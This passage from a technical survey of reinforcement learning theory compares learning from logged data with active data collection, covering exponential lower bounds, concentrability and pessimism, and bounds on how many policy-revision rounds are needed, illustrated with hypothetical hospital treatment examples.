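Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári constructed problems with linear optimal values in which even online learners need exponentially many samples. Those problems have noisy feedback and a fixed length, and Zanette notes that exact feedback makes them easy. Linear optimal values alone therefore don't guarantee efficient learning, even online. Zanette showed that some problems with linear optimal values are easy for an online learner but practically impossible for a batch learner.

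### Extrapolation

Noisy observations make episodes of fixed length hard for batch learners again. Wang and colleagues assumed that the values of every policy are linear in d features, and that the data cover all d directions as evenly as possible. They proved that estimating a policy's value to within a constant can still take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the episode length.

The example has H levels. Each level contains d/2 ordinary states, which the data cover equally, and one special state, which the data never contain. With eight features, there are four ordinary states per level, and the feature vector of the special state is half the sum of theirs. If the ordinary states are each worth v, the linear formula must give the special state a value of 2v. One of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next level. Under that action, an ordinary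 state is worth twice as much as an ordinary state one level later.

Over 20 levels, this doubling multiplies any error in the final rewards by about a million. The final rewards in the data are +1 or −1, with a mean of either zero or about one millionth. The policy being evaluated is worth 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Telling these cases apart takes about 10^12 samples.

This is *extrapolation*. The formula turns small errors where there are data into larger errors where there are none. A single extrapolation would only double the error here, but bootstrapping feeds each level's estimate into the one before, so the error grows exponentially. In the hidden-cap problem, every observation is exact, so there is no error to magnify. Bootstrapping plays a part in both problems, but the remedies differ. Enough samples at the same points will eventually overcome extrapolation, whereas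 recovering information that has cancelled requires data from new points.

An active learner solves Wang and colleagues' example in one episode, because every episode begins in the special state of the first level. The reward there is exactly 0 in one version and 0.5 in the other when there are eight features. But a passive learner with a log of real episodes would find this out just as quickly. The example with 20 levels has only 100 states, and Zanette points out that a dataset covering all of them would make the problem easy. The theorem is therefore mostly a reason not to judge data by how evenly they cover the features. Wang and colleagues also proved an exponential bound for data from one fixed policy, under a weaker linearity assumption. In that setting an active learner does have an advantage, since it can run the policy it wants to evaluate.

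### Data that cover every policy

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that good coverage does not remove the problem. Poor coverage could explain the two results above, since Wang and colleagues' data omit a state that every episode visits, and no dataset of reasonable size covers everything that some policy might do in the hidden-cap problem.

The usual measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*, C*, the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Foster and colleagues bounded this ratio for every policy, which is a much stronger requirement. In their example, the ratio never exceeds 16, there are two actions, and the values of every policy are on a list of two candidates. The number of samples needed still grows at least in proportion to the cube root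 of the number of states, S, which can be arbitrarily large.

Their example amounts to a choice between two treatments. The old treatment succeeds three eighths of the time. The new one succeeds either a quarter or half of the time, and the learner must find out which. The new treatment puts each patient into one of a vast number of intermediate conditions. The data are separate one-step records that mix conditions the new treatment can cause with conditions that no treatment causes.

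In the first version, the new treatment can cause half of the recorded conditions, and a quarter of those lead to success. In the second, it can cause a quarter of them, and half of those lead to success. One record in eight therefore shows a success in both versions. The irrelevant conditions, which the treatment can't cause, lead to an outcome whose worth the data never show, and that outcome is also equally common in both versions. To separate relevant from irrelevant conditions, the learner would have to see the same ones repeatedly, and there are too many for that. The list of candidates doesn't help, because all the conditions have the same value. Foster and colleagues call this problem *over-coverage*, because the data would be easy to use without the irrelevant conditions.

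Even for 100 trillion states, the proof only rules out datasets of fewer than about 2,300 records. But continuous measurements allow any number of states, so no fixed amount of data is enough for all problems of this kind.

An active learner would give the new treatment to about 45 patients and count the successes. Foster and colleagues make the same argument in general terms, noting that there are only two candidate policies and that the number of episodes needed to try them doesn't depend on S. Adapting isn't essential here either. If a hospital assigned the two treatments by a coin flip and followed each patient to the end, about 90 patients would be enough.

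### Complete episodes

Data that include conditions no treatment can cause are an odd kind of record, and Foster and colleagues proved a second theorem for data that policies generate. The number of samples must then be at least proportional to the smallest of

$$\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\qquad 2^{C/32},\qquad 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

where C is an upper limit on the coverage ratio for every policy. The example stacks many layers of misleading conditions on top of each other. Patients can now reach the outcome that would reveal the answer, but only with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

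Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that these data still don't resemble a log, because they come only from the first two steps of each episode and the proof depends on hiding everything later. They proved an exponential lower bound for off-policy evaluation with complete episodes. Their construction has two actions, and the coverage ratio for the policy being evaluated grows only polynomially with the horizon. Realizability holds only for that policy.

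Their explanation is that if the learner sees two states only once each, and every candidate gives them the same values, it cannot tell them apart. The best it can do is treat them as one state, which creates a simplified model whose transitions don't match those of real patients. In that model, the policy being evaluated may spend much of its time where the data are exponentially rare, even though it rarely goes there in reality. Complete episodes don't solve this, because few follow that policy from start to finish.

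Whether complete episodes are enough depends on how much realizability one assumes. Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) proved in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* that they are enough if the values of every policy are linear and the data cover every policy. An active learner can easily solve Jia and colleagues' problem by running the policy and averaging the results. The number of episodes it needs depends on the horizon and the desired accuracy but not on the number of states.

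### Data that cover only the best policy

Few real datasets cover every policy. Under *partial coverage*, the data need only cover the best one, so that C* is small. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, asked whether this is enough if the learner's list contains the optimal values (realizability) and also satisfies *Bellman completeness*. Completeness requires that taking any candidate as the value of the next state and working back one step gives a function that is also available to the learner. This is a demanding condition because, as Che explains, adding candidates to a list can destroy completeness, though it never destroys realizability.

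Liu and colleagues proved that these assumptions together are not enough. The number of samples must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\right\}$$

where Δ is the smallest difference, in any state, between the values of the best action and the next best.

In the basic example, a patient first receives treatment u or v. One of them gives a slightly higher immediate reward, by Δ, and leads to condition B, while the other leads to condition A. Between the first and last decisions, each patient passes through one of a great many intermediate states, so separate one-step records don't show which treatment leads to which condition. At the last decision, the data contain only treatment z, which gives a reward of 1 in condition B and 0 in condition A. In A, one of two untried treatments would give a reward of 1, but the other would give −2.

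The optimal values of A and B are both 1, so knowing them does not help the learner choose between u and v. It also can't risk an untried treatment, so if it guesses wrong at the start, it ends up in A and can do no better than z. A random guess loses about ½ on average. Ordinarily, a learner that confuses two actions whose values differ by Δ loses only Δ. Here u and v are almost equally good for a doctor who knows how to treat A, but very different for one who doesn't.

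Liu and colleagues extended the result to complete episodes, where the minimum also includes 2^H and the bound is smaller by a factor polynomial in H. Even a proper log that covers the best policy well can therefore be insufficient when the horizon is long and the number of states is very large.

The theorem's list has only four candidates, and acting on the right one is optimal. An active learner can try the four resulting policies and keep the best, however many states there are. This also works for complete episodes if the list stays that short. In the basic example, the learner can do better by giving one patient u and then z. The final reward shows whether u leads to B, and no one receives an untried treatment.

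## Proofs that logged data can be enough, and the conditions they need

In problems small enough to store as a table, passive data are enough if they cover the best policy, and they can require fewer episodes than active collection. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, report that the most efficient active method needs SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For passive data, Chen and colleagues give the same formula with the concentrability coefficient C* in place of the number of actions A. If there are 25 dose combinations and C* is 5, the passive learner needs roughly a fifth as many patients, because good records already concentrate on the doses that experienced doctors favour, while an active learner starts with no knowledge and must try every dose.

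### How C* measures coverage

Write d(s, a) for the share of its decisions that the best policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ(s, a) for that pair's share of the records. Then

$$C^{*} = \max_{s,a}\ \frac{d(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

In the invented table of 1,000 vasopressin decisions, 50 records show a doctor starting the drug while blood pressure was falling, so μ is 0.05 for that pair. If the best policy would spend 20% of its decisions there, the ratio is 4. If it would instead spend 15% of its decisions starting the drug while pressure is still steady, which the table contains only three times, C* is at least 50. (With discounting, later decisions count for less in d. With a fixed horizon, one works out the ratios separately for each step.)

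C* is at least 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1, and it equals 1 when the recorded doctors followed the best policy. It is infinite if the best policy visits a pair that is missing from the records. Pairs that the best policy never visits have a ratio of zero, so the records don't need to contain them.

### Pessimism

A learner that trusts all its estimates equally can choose badly even when the data cover the best policy. Chen and colleagues give an example with one decision and two treatments. The treatments' average scores are 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 1 between patients. All patients but one received the better treatment, so C* is almost exactly 1. The remaining patient scores above 1 about 16% of the time, which makes the worse treatment look better. Adding patients on the better treatment does not reduce this risk. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and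 Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved that choosing the highest recorded average can lose nearly 0.3 per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when C* is at most 1.1, however large the dataset is.

*Pessimism* corrects this by lowering each estimate according to how few records support it. For a single decision with A treatments, Chen and colleagues subtract

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4A/\delta)}{n}}$$

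from the average of a treatment with n patients, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 3.2 for the treatment with one patient and 0.03 for a treatment with 10,000. The lone patient would now have to score about 4.2 to mislead the learner, which happens about once in 60,000 datasets.

With several decisions in a row, the method has four steps.

1. Estimate the probability of each next state from the recorded counts, as in the plug-in method.
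2. Work out a penalty b(s, a) for each state-action pair, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the pair's count.
3. Compute values in the penalised model, starting from zero and repeating the update below until the values settle.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest value.

$$q(s,a) = \max\Big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} q(s',a') - b(s,a),\ \ 0 \,\Big\}$$

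An action with no records gets the lowest possible value, zero. The updates also spread the penalties backwards to earlier actions, so a common treatment loses value if it often leads to a condition that doctors rarely recorded. This steers the learner away from situations where it has little data for choosing a treatment.

The reason why it is enough to cover one good policy is easiest to see with a single decision. Write v for a treatment's true average and ℓ for its recorded average minus the penalty. With high probability, every recorded average is within its penalty b of the truth, and then

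$$v(\text{best}) \le \ell(\text{best}) + 2b(\text{best}) \le \ell(\text{chosen}) + 2b(\text{best}) \le v(\text{chosen}) + 2b(\text{best})$$

The middle step holds because the learner chose the treatment with the highest ℓ. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best treatment, whatever the penalties on the others. Scarce data on a bad treatment can only make it look worse. Since the best treatment has about N/C* of the N records, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(C*/N). Over several decisions, the loss depends in the same way on the penalties along the course the best policy would follow.

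Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that the same argument works for any policy, not just the best one. If the records do not cover the best policy, the learner still does nearly as well as the best policy they do cover. Che warns that no better result can be guaranteed without further data.

### How many records are enough

For discounted problems, the number of recorded decisions that a pessimistic learner needs is, apart from logarithmic factors,

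$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

Chi and colleagues state this bound and a lower bound of the same form, so no other method can succeed with substantially less data in the worst case. The learner doesn't have to know C*.

In Chen and colleagues' proof of the lower bound, patients start in one of S − 1 good conditions. In each condition, one of two treatments keeps the patient there slightly longer, and the better treatment varies by condition. The difference between the treatments is so small that detecting it takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) records. The learner has to detect it in most of the S − 1 conditions, and only about one record in C* concerns any of them. Multiplying these three numbers gives the formula for the bound.

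Chi and colleagues state their lower bound for a clipped version of C*, which counts any share d(s, a) above 1/S as 1/S. Chen and colleagues prove the lower bound for C* itself, for problems with more than 12 states and C* above 2. The upper bound holds for both versions. When the data is spread evenly over all state-action pairs, the clipped version gives a better result because it is at most A, and the formula becomes the one for state-action sampling with a simulator.

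Rashidinejad and colleagues' earlier bound had the fifth power of 1/(1 − γ). *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduced this to the third power, which removes a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Its method bases the penalty on how much the value of the next state varies, so an action gets a small penalty if its likely consequences are all about equally good.

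For complete episodes of fixed length H, the corresponding number of episodes is H³SC*/ε². The reward can be as high as 1 at every step, so the total can be as high as H. If the permitted error is expressed as a share η of that maximum, the formula becomes HSC*/η², which grows only in proportion to H.

The required number of episodes can still be large when it grows moderately. For a problem the size of ICU-Sepsis, which has 716 states and about 13 steps, the formula with C* = 2 and η = 0.05 gives about 7 million episodes in the worst case. That is more than 400 times the number of patients in the records used to build the ICU-Sepsis model.

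Large problems need function approximation, and good coverage may then not be enough, even with realizability. Che lists some stronger assumptions under which covering a single policy is still enough. One is that the rewards and transition probabilities, not just the values, are linear in the features. A linear function of the features can then still represent the target after the learner subtracts its penalty.

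### Expert records and varied records

Before this work, researchers mostly used imitation when the data came from an expert, and estimated the value of every action when the data covered everything. Rashidinejad and colleagues used C* to describe the whole range between these two cases, and asked whether one method could handle all of it.

They answered this fully for problems with one decision per patient and S ≥ 2 kinds of patients. The loss of a pessimistic learner is, apart from constants and logarithms,

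$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^{*}-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}$$

and no method can do better. With pure expert data, C* is 1 and the square root vanishes. The learner then errs only on kinds of patients that are missing from the records. With 100 kinds of patients and 10,000 records, the formula gives a loss of 0.01 for C* = 1 and 0.11 for C* = 2. Halving the loss takes twice as many records in the expert case and about four times as many in the other.

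For longer episodes, they proved the fast rate only when C* is within about 1/N of 1, and the slow rate above that. They conjectured that the transition between the two rates is smooth in this case too.

Pessimism is not always the best method, even in the simplest problem, where all patients are alike. If C* is below 2, doctors gave the best treatment more than half of the time, so the learner can pick the most common one. If they gave it to two thirds of patients, the expected loss from this method with 100 records is at most 0.3% of the reward range, and it falls exponentially as records accumulate. But the method fails completely when C* is above 2. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single way of setting the penalty is optimal in both cases. Someone who knows that most doctors are right is therefore better off copying them, but they can't learn this from the records.

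### Tasks without an end

Expert records have a weakness in tasks that go on indefinitely, such as managing a chronic disease, where the goal is the highest average reward per step. Xiao and colleagues' proof that no finite amount of passive data suffices for such tasks made no assumption about coverage. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, worked out what the data would have to cover. Their method loses at most about

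$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,h}{m}} \qquad\text{if}\qquad n(s) \ \ge\ m\,\rho(s) + T^{2}\ \text{ for every state } s,$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here n(s) is the number of times the records show the best action in state s, ρ(s) is the share of time that the best policy spends there in the long run, and m measures the amount of data. The *bias span* h is how much total reward a patient under the best policy gains by starting in the best state and not the worst. The *hitting radius* T is the time the best policy needs, on average and from the worst starting point, to reach some central state.

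The T² term requires records even from states where the best policy spends no time in the long run. Zurek and colleagues show why with a two-state example. In medical terms, a patient is either well, with a reward of 1 per step, or ill, with a reward of 0. In each state, one treatment keeps the patient there, and the other moves the patient to the opposite state with a small probability, 1/m for well patients and 1/T for ill ones. The best policy keeps well patients well, so in the long run no patient is ill.

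Suppose the records contain each treatment m times for well patients and T times for ill ones. With T = 10 and a large m, about 13% of such datasets show no patient changing state at all. All the treatments then look the same. A learner may choose the one that occasionally makes well patients ill, together with the one that keeps ill patients ill, and its average reward in the long run is 0 instead of 1. (It could hedge by alternating treatments at random, so the full proof adds many more useless treatments for ill patients.)

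A larger m only delays the first illness, which makes no difference over unlimited time. If the task ended after far fewer than m steps, the same mistake would hardly matter. The learner needs data on how to recover, and excellent doctors may leave little of it because their patients seldom get into trouble. A limited amount is enough, however, because the T² requirement does not grow with the accuracy demanded. Zurek and colleagues also proved that a number of recovery records proportional to T can be too few, so their requirement is too high by at most a factor of about T.

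### C* on the combination lock

These results are consistent with Xiao and colleagues' exponential lower bound. On the combination lock with two doses and 20 steps, the best policy takes the last correct step in every episode. If the hospital chooses doses by flipping a fair coin, only one episode in 2^20 does so, and C* is about a million. Because C* is a factor in the bound for covered data, that bound is exponential too.

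Drawing a whole deterministic policy at random for each patient guarantees a C* of at most A^min(H, S). Xiao and colleagues' lower bound implies that no logging policy can guarantee a much smaller C* for every problem of a given size, because the pessimistic method would then need fewer episodes than they proved necessary.

The exponential data requirement comes from the lock's dead end, not from the coin. Suppose instead that a wrong dose loses only that step's benefit, and the patient moves on to the next step either way. Half of the patients at each step now receive the right dose, so C* is 2. As before, only one patient in a million receives all 20 right doses, but the learner doesn't need such a patient because bootstrapping lets it learn each step from different patients.

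### A good average is not coverage

The lock example showed that a nearly optimal logging policy can still produce useless data, and C* quantifies this. If all scores on the lock are raised by 10, usual care is known to average 10 and the complete protocol averages either 10.2 or 9.8. If the protocol is beneficial, doctors who choose doses by coin flip achieve 98% of the best possible score, but C* is about a million.

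Now suppose one hospital in ten follows the protocol from start to finish, while the others continue as before. The overall average rises only from 10 to 10.02, but C* falls from a million to about 10 because one episode in ten now contains the whole path. With about 680 patients, we can expect the 68 completions needed to settle whether the protocol helps. Arranging this would require already knowing the protocol, since one picked at random would almost certainly be wrong.

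A log can also have a low average score and good coverage. If the other nine hospitals gave a harmful treatment with a score of 0, the average score in the log would be about 1, and C* would still be 10. This log would be far more useful to a batch learner than the one that averaged 98% of the best possible score.

The general formula is conservative for this chain. With ε = 0.1 and C* = 10, H³SC*/ε² is 168 million, compared with the 680 patients above. The formula covers problems with randomness at every step and something to learn in every state, whereas here each dose always has the same effect and only one average is uncertain. The formula is more useful for estimating how the need for data grows than for deciding how many patients a hospital should recruit.

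### Conditions that favour passive data

| Condition | Term in the bounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | H³ or 1/(1 − γ)³, and the exponent min(S − 1, H) | Fewer errors add up, and fewer right actions have to occur in a row |
| Few states | S, and the same exponent | There are fewer separate facts to learn |
| Several decision makers with different habits | C* | If one in k consistently follows the best policy, C* is at most k |
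| Reversible errors | C*, and T² if the task has no end | Patients still reach later states after a mistake, and recovery is quick to learn |
| Expert demonstrations | C* − 1 | The slow part of the error nearly vanishes |

One condition can make up for the absence of another. In the example with ten hospitals, the horizon is long and errors are permanent, but the logged data are enough because one hospital is consistent. In the version of the lock without a dead end, no doctor is consistent or expert, but the logged data are enough because errors are reversible.

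These conditions can also conflict. Expert records bring C* close to 1 but contain few mistakes, so they may lack the examples of recovery that an endless task requires. Recording more detail about each patient may be necessary to make the Markov assumption plausible, but it increases the number of states.

### Checking the conditions

The horizon is the easiest condition to check, since the records contain the length of every episode. Counting the states in a table is also easy. The bounds all assume that there is no hidden confounder, meaning that the states include everything that influenced both the decisions and the outcomes, which is harder to check.

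If the records identify who made each decision, an analyst can see whether doctors differ consistently, but not whether any of them is right. A log without mistakes contains no recoveries, so it is no evidence that mistakes are reversible. Expertise is even harder to establish, because doctors who always agree may all be wrong. Good outcomes also don't imply good coverage, as the hospital with 98% of the best score illustrates.

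C* depends on the best policy, which the learner is trying to find. Suppose the coin-flipping hospital has treated 10,000 patients on the lock. There is a 99% chance that none completed the protocol. C* is at most 4 if the protocol is harmful, because the best policy is then to leave it at the first step, and about a million if the protocol is beneficial. If no patient completed the protocol, the records are the same in both cases, so C* cannot be calculated from them.

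An analyst can, however, estimate how well the data cover a particular policy. For a written guideline, the estimated model shows roughly which states patients treated under it would pass through, and the counts show how often doctors took the recommended actions in those states. If outside knowledge narrows the plausible treatments to a short list, the hospital can check each one. In the lock example, this check would show that the data contain no evidence about the protocol, but someone would have to propose the protocol first.

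Pessimism also provides a guarantee that doesn't depend on C*. With high probability, the value a pessimistic algorithm computes for its chosen policy is no higher than the policy's true value. A hospital could compare this lower bound with its doctors' average outcome, which it can calculate from its records. If the bound is higher, the data support a change of treatment, even though nobody knows how much better the best policy would be.

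In practice, the minimum may be too low to be useful. Chi and colleagues suggest 144 as the constant in their penalty. For the roughly 220,000 decisions in the sepsis records, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, a single state-action pair would need about 290,000 records, more than the whole dataset, to reduce the penalty to a tenth of a standard deviation of the next state's value. A smaller penalty may well work better, but the proof doesn't cover it.

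## Theory of how few changes of policy are enough

A hospital that cannot change its treatment plan after every patient may still be able to revise it a few times, for example whenever an ethics committee meets. Theorists model this by dividing data collection into *rounds*, also called batches or deployments. The hospital fixes a policy before each round and looks at the results only after the round ends. The number of rounds can range from one, which is passive collection, to one per patient, which is fully active collection.

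On the combination lock with two doses, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, a hospital that chooses every dose by coin flip needs about 71 million patients. Revising the policy once reduces this to about 37,000. In the first round, about 20,000 patients receive doses chosen by coin flip. On average, five of them receive the right first 12 doses, and one such patient is enough to reveal those doses. In the second round, every patient gets the 12 known doses, followed by coin flips for the other eight. One patient in 256 completes the protocol, so about 17,000 patients provide the 68 completions needed to learn whether it helps.

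| Rounds | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71 million |
| 2 | 38,000 |
| 3 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 700 |
| A new round for every patient | 88 at most |

(Each round that searches for the path has a chance of just under 1% of failing to find the next stretch.)

With k rounds, some patient has to receive the right treatments by chance for only about H/k steps at a time, where H is the length of the episode. The number of patients needed therefore grows roughly like A^(H/k), where A is the number of treatments available at each step. For any fixed k, this is still exponential in H. To keep the number of patients polynomial in H, the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to H.

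### Exploring before there is a reward

The lock is unusually simple because it has one path and each dose always has the same effect. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method for any problem small enough to store as a table. The learner first collects data without seeing any rewards. It is then given a reward function and must find an epsilon-optimal policy without collecting more data. This is useful when people revise the reward by trial and error, because they can reuse the same data for every version.

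The method has four steps.

1. For each state s and each step h, pretend that being in s at step h earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The best policy for this reward is the one most likely to reach s at that step.
2. Run an ordinary active algorithm on each pretend reward and keep all the policies it tries. Alter them so that they choose an action at random on reaching s at step h.
3. For each new episode, draw one of the stored policies at random, follow it and record what happens.
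4. Use the plug-in method on the recorded data to find a policy for whatever reward is supplied.

The method can neglect states that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2SH²), because together they contribute at most ε/2 to the value of any policy. For the remaining states, the data contain each state-action pair at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy would visit it. On the 20-step lock, 2SAH is 1,680, whereas the corresponding factor for coin flips is about a million.

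Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is at most

$$\frac{H^{5}S^{2}A}{\varepsilon^{2}} + \frac{S^{4}AH^{7}}{\varepsilon}$$

The first term comes from step 3, which is passive, and the second from the active search in steps 1 and 2. Active collection therefore makes up a smaller share of the total as the required accuracy increases. For a table the size of ICU-Sepsis, however, the passive part would dominate only at an accuracy ε below about 10^(−8).

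Jin and colleagues also proved that any such method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes, which is S times as many as for a single known reward. The extra factor of S arises because a learner that must be ready for any reward has to know the whole distribution over next states, rather than just the average value of the next state. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes a simpler method that directly reduces the uncertainty about the value of every policy under every reward, and this method has a better upper bound.

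### Why a learner can change its policy rarely

The active algorithm in Jin and colleagues' method may change its policy after any episode, but it seldom needs to. RL Theory explains that estimates improve slowly, with an error proportional to 1/√n after n observations. Halving the error takes four times as much data, so after 10,000 patients, one more hardly ever justifies a new policy. If a hospital treats 1,000 patients in the first round and doubles the number each round, it needs only ten rounds to treat a million, and the number of policy changes grows logarithmically with the number of patients.

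Even fewer rounds are enough to keep the *regret* low, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. Suppose again that a million patients each need one decision, with a reward between 0 and 1. A first round of 1,000 patients can lose at most 1,000 in total reward. Ignoring constants, its results narrow the choice to treatments within 1/√1,000 of the best, so the second round can include about 31,600 patients before losing another 1,000. By the same reasoning, the third round can include 178,000 patients and the fourth 422,000, and the fifth covers everyone else. For K patients, the number of rounds grows like log₂ log₂ K, which is 4.3 for a million patients and 4.9 for a billion.

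### Long episodes need more rounds

When each patient needs several decisions, the learner also needs rounds to learn how to reach the later states. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for tabular problems that uses on the order of H + log₂ log₂ K rounds, with lengths fixed before the first episode. After each round, the method discards every policy that is almost certainly worse than some other. In the next round, it follows a mixture of the remaining policies, chosen so that the data cover all of them. Its regret is about √(SAH³K) for large K, which is close to the best that even a fully active learner can do.

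They also proved that any method whose regret grows only like √K, apart from factors polynomial in S, A and H, needs at least about

$$\frac{H}{\log_A K} + \log_2\log_2 K$$

rounds. The first term reflects the same difficulty as the lock, since among K patients chance gets somebody through about log_A K steps. The upper bound is much less practical than the small number of rounds suggests. It contains an extra term that doesn't grow with K but comes to about 10^31 for a table the size of ICU-Sepsis, so it guarantees nothing for any real number of patients.

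In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) judged algorithms only by the quality of the final policy, not by losses along the way. They studied problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d features, and required the number of episodes per round to be polynomial. Even with those losses ignored, the number of rounds must grow almost in proportion to H. Each round moves what they call the information boundary forward by only a few steps. In their medical example, patients may drop out if an early stage of treatment doesn't work, which leaves too few for studying the next stage.

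Their method needs about H rounds if the institution can draw a different policy for each patient within a round. (The size of each round also depends on how hard some directions of the feature space are to reach.) If everyone in a round must follow the same deterministic policy, it needs about dH rounds, because each round then explores only a few directions.

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, found that for tables, reward-free exploration takes about HSA changes of policy and low regret takes about HSA log log T, where T measures the amount of interaction. HSA matches the dH result for linear problems, because a table is a linear problem with one feature for each of its SA state-action pairs. Their lower bound cannot apply to mixtures, because Zhang and colleagues' method would violate it. Ignoring constants, a table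 the size of ICU-Sepsis would take 13 rounds with mixtures and about 230,000 without them. Randomising between patients is therefore a good substitute for revising the policy often.

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation under Adaptivity Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2021) gives an earlier method for the same linear problems. It uses about √(T/(dH)) rounds scheduled in advance, which is about 60 for a million interactions (T), 21 features (d) and 13 steps (H). The method is designed for low regret, a stricter goal than a good final policy.

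### Linear values can require more than two rounds

In Zanette's hidden-cap problem, two rounds are enough, one to find the ideal mixture of drugs and one to test it. But Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023) proved in *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* that some adaptation is not always enough to remove the exponential barrier.

They kept Zanette's favourable conditions, with d features and exact feedback, but hid many directions of the weights at once instead of one. After a first round of polynomially many queries, the data can still contain no information about a space of d^(1/4) dimensions. The learner now knows this space and can aim its next queries there, but the same argument leaves d^(1/16) dimensions hidden after the second round. After k rounds, d^(1/4^k) dimensions remain, and exploring them takes a number of queries exponential in that dimension. That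 number becomes polynomial in d only when k is on the order of log log d.

Since log log d is below 3 even for a million features, the theorem doesn't imply that realistic problems need many rounds. It does show that no fixed number of rounds is enough for every d. The hard problems have infinitely many actions, and the bound no longer holds if the number of actions is finite. For finding a good policy, Johnson and colleagues proved the bound only for learners that query individual state-action pairs, not for learners that follow whole policies. They don't know whether log log d rounds are ever enough. A learner that can choose each query after seeing the earlier results can evaluate a policy exactly with d queries if the features cover every direction.

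### One exploratory policy designed from old data

A hospital can treat its old records as the first round of data collection. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (Zhang and Zanette, 2023) shows how to use such records to design a single exploratory policy, which then runs without being changed in response to results.

The method starts by counting how often each transition, from a state and action to a next state, appears in the records. It keeps those that appear at least

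$$\Phi = 6H^{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{12HS^{2}A}{\delta}\right)$$

times. In place of every other transition, it puts one to an artificial dead end where all rewards are zero. The result is a reduced model of the parts of the problem that the learner knows how to navigate. A reward-free exploration algorithm then practises on this model, and each simulated episode yields a policy. The exploratory policy is a uniform mixture of all of them. After the hospital has followed it for a fixed number of episodes, the learner re-estimates the reduced model from the new data and computes the best policy for the reward it is given.

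The threshold Φ doesn't depend on ε. A rough estimate of the transitions is enough to steer patients to where data are needed, even if it is far too rough for choosing the final treatment. The number of new episodes is about H²S²A/ε², which matches the lower bound for reward-free exploration up to logarithmic factors.

The final policy is only *locally* near-optimal, meaning that its value is within ε of the best possible in the reduced problem, where the learner earns nothing after taking a transition that isn't well recorded. If the old records contain every transition often enough, the reduced problem is the same as the real one, so the policy is near-optimal in the real problem too. If there are no records, every first action leads to the dead end, so the learner can only find the action with the best immediate reward.

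This is why the result doesn't contradict Xiao and colleagues' exponential bound, which applies to a learner that starts with no data. Suppose a million earlier patients went through the 20-step lock with doses chosen by coin flip. With δ = 0.05, Φ is about 37,000, so only the first four steps of the protocol pass the threshold. Those four steps contain no reward, so every policy has a local value of zero. The method may therefore return a policy that never completes the protocol, even if the protocol is beneficial.

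Zhang and Zanette also worked out how many old records are needed for the policy to be near-optimal in the real problem. The number is proportional to C*/ε, compared with C*/ε² for learning from old records alone. The amount of new data needed doesn't depend on C*. The advantage appears when coverage is poor but not absent and the required accuracy is high. The proof's threshold, Φ, is too high for the sepsis records. It would be about 25,000, and with some 220,000 recorded decisions, at most eight different transitions could pass it.

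### Combining logged data with active collection

If the institution can revise its plan more than once, new episodes can also fill gaps in the records. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, measured the gaps with C*(σ), a relaxed version of C* that may leave out state-action pairs making up at most a share σ of the best policy's decisions. In the vasopressin table, if 15% of the best policy's decisions are to start the drug while pressure is steady, that pair alone makes C* at least 50. If no other pair has a ratio above 4, C*(0.15) is at most 4.

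The algorithm has three stages. In the first, the learner works through the steps of the episode one at a time and collects enough new data to estimate roughly where any policy would lead. In the second, it computes and follows two exploratory policies. One imitates the old data, which is useful if that data resembles the best policy's behaviour, and the other explores what the old data covers poorly. In the third, which is the only stage that uses rewards, a pessimistic batch method computes a policy from the old and new data together.

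Li and colleagues proved that combining records with new episodes can require less data than either purely passive or purely active learning. The number of new episodes may only need to be proportional to σ, the share that the records do not cover. On the lock, coin-flip records with a C* of about a million have a C*(0.5) of only 1,024, because they cover the first ten steps much better than the last ten. The hospital can therefore concentrate its new episodes on the second half of the protocol.

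### Old data from a different environment

Both methods assume that the old data come from the same environment as the new. Records from another hospital, or from before a change in patients or equipment, violate this assumption, and simply pooling them with new data can mislead the learner indefinitely. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, analysed problems in which the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of known patterns. The d weights are unknown and may differ between the old and new environments by at most a known distance Δ.

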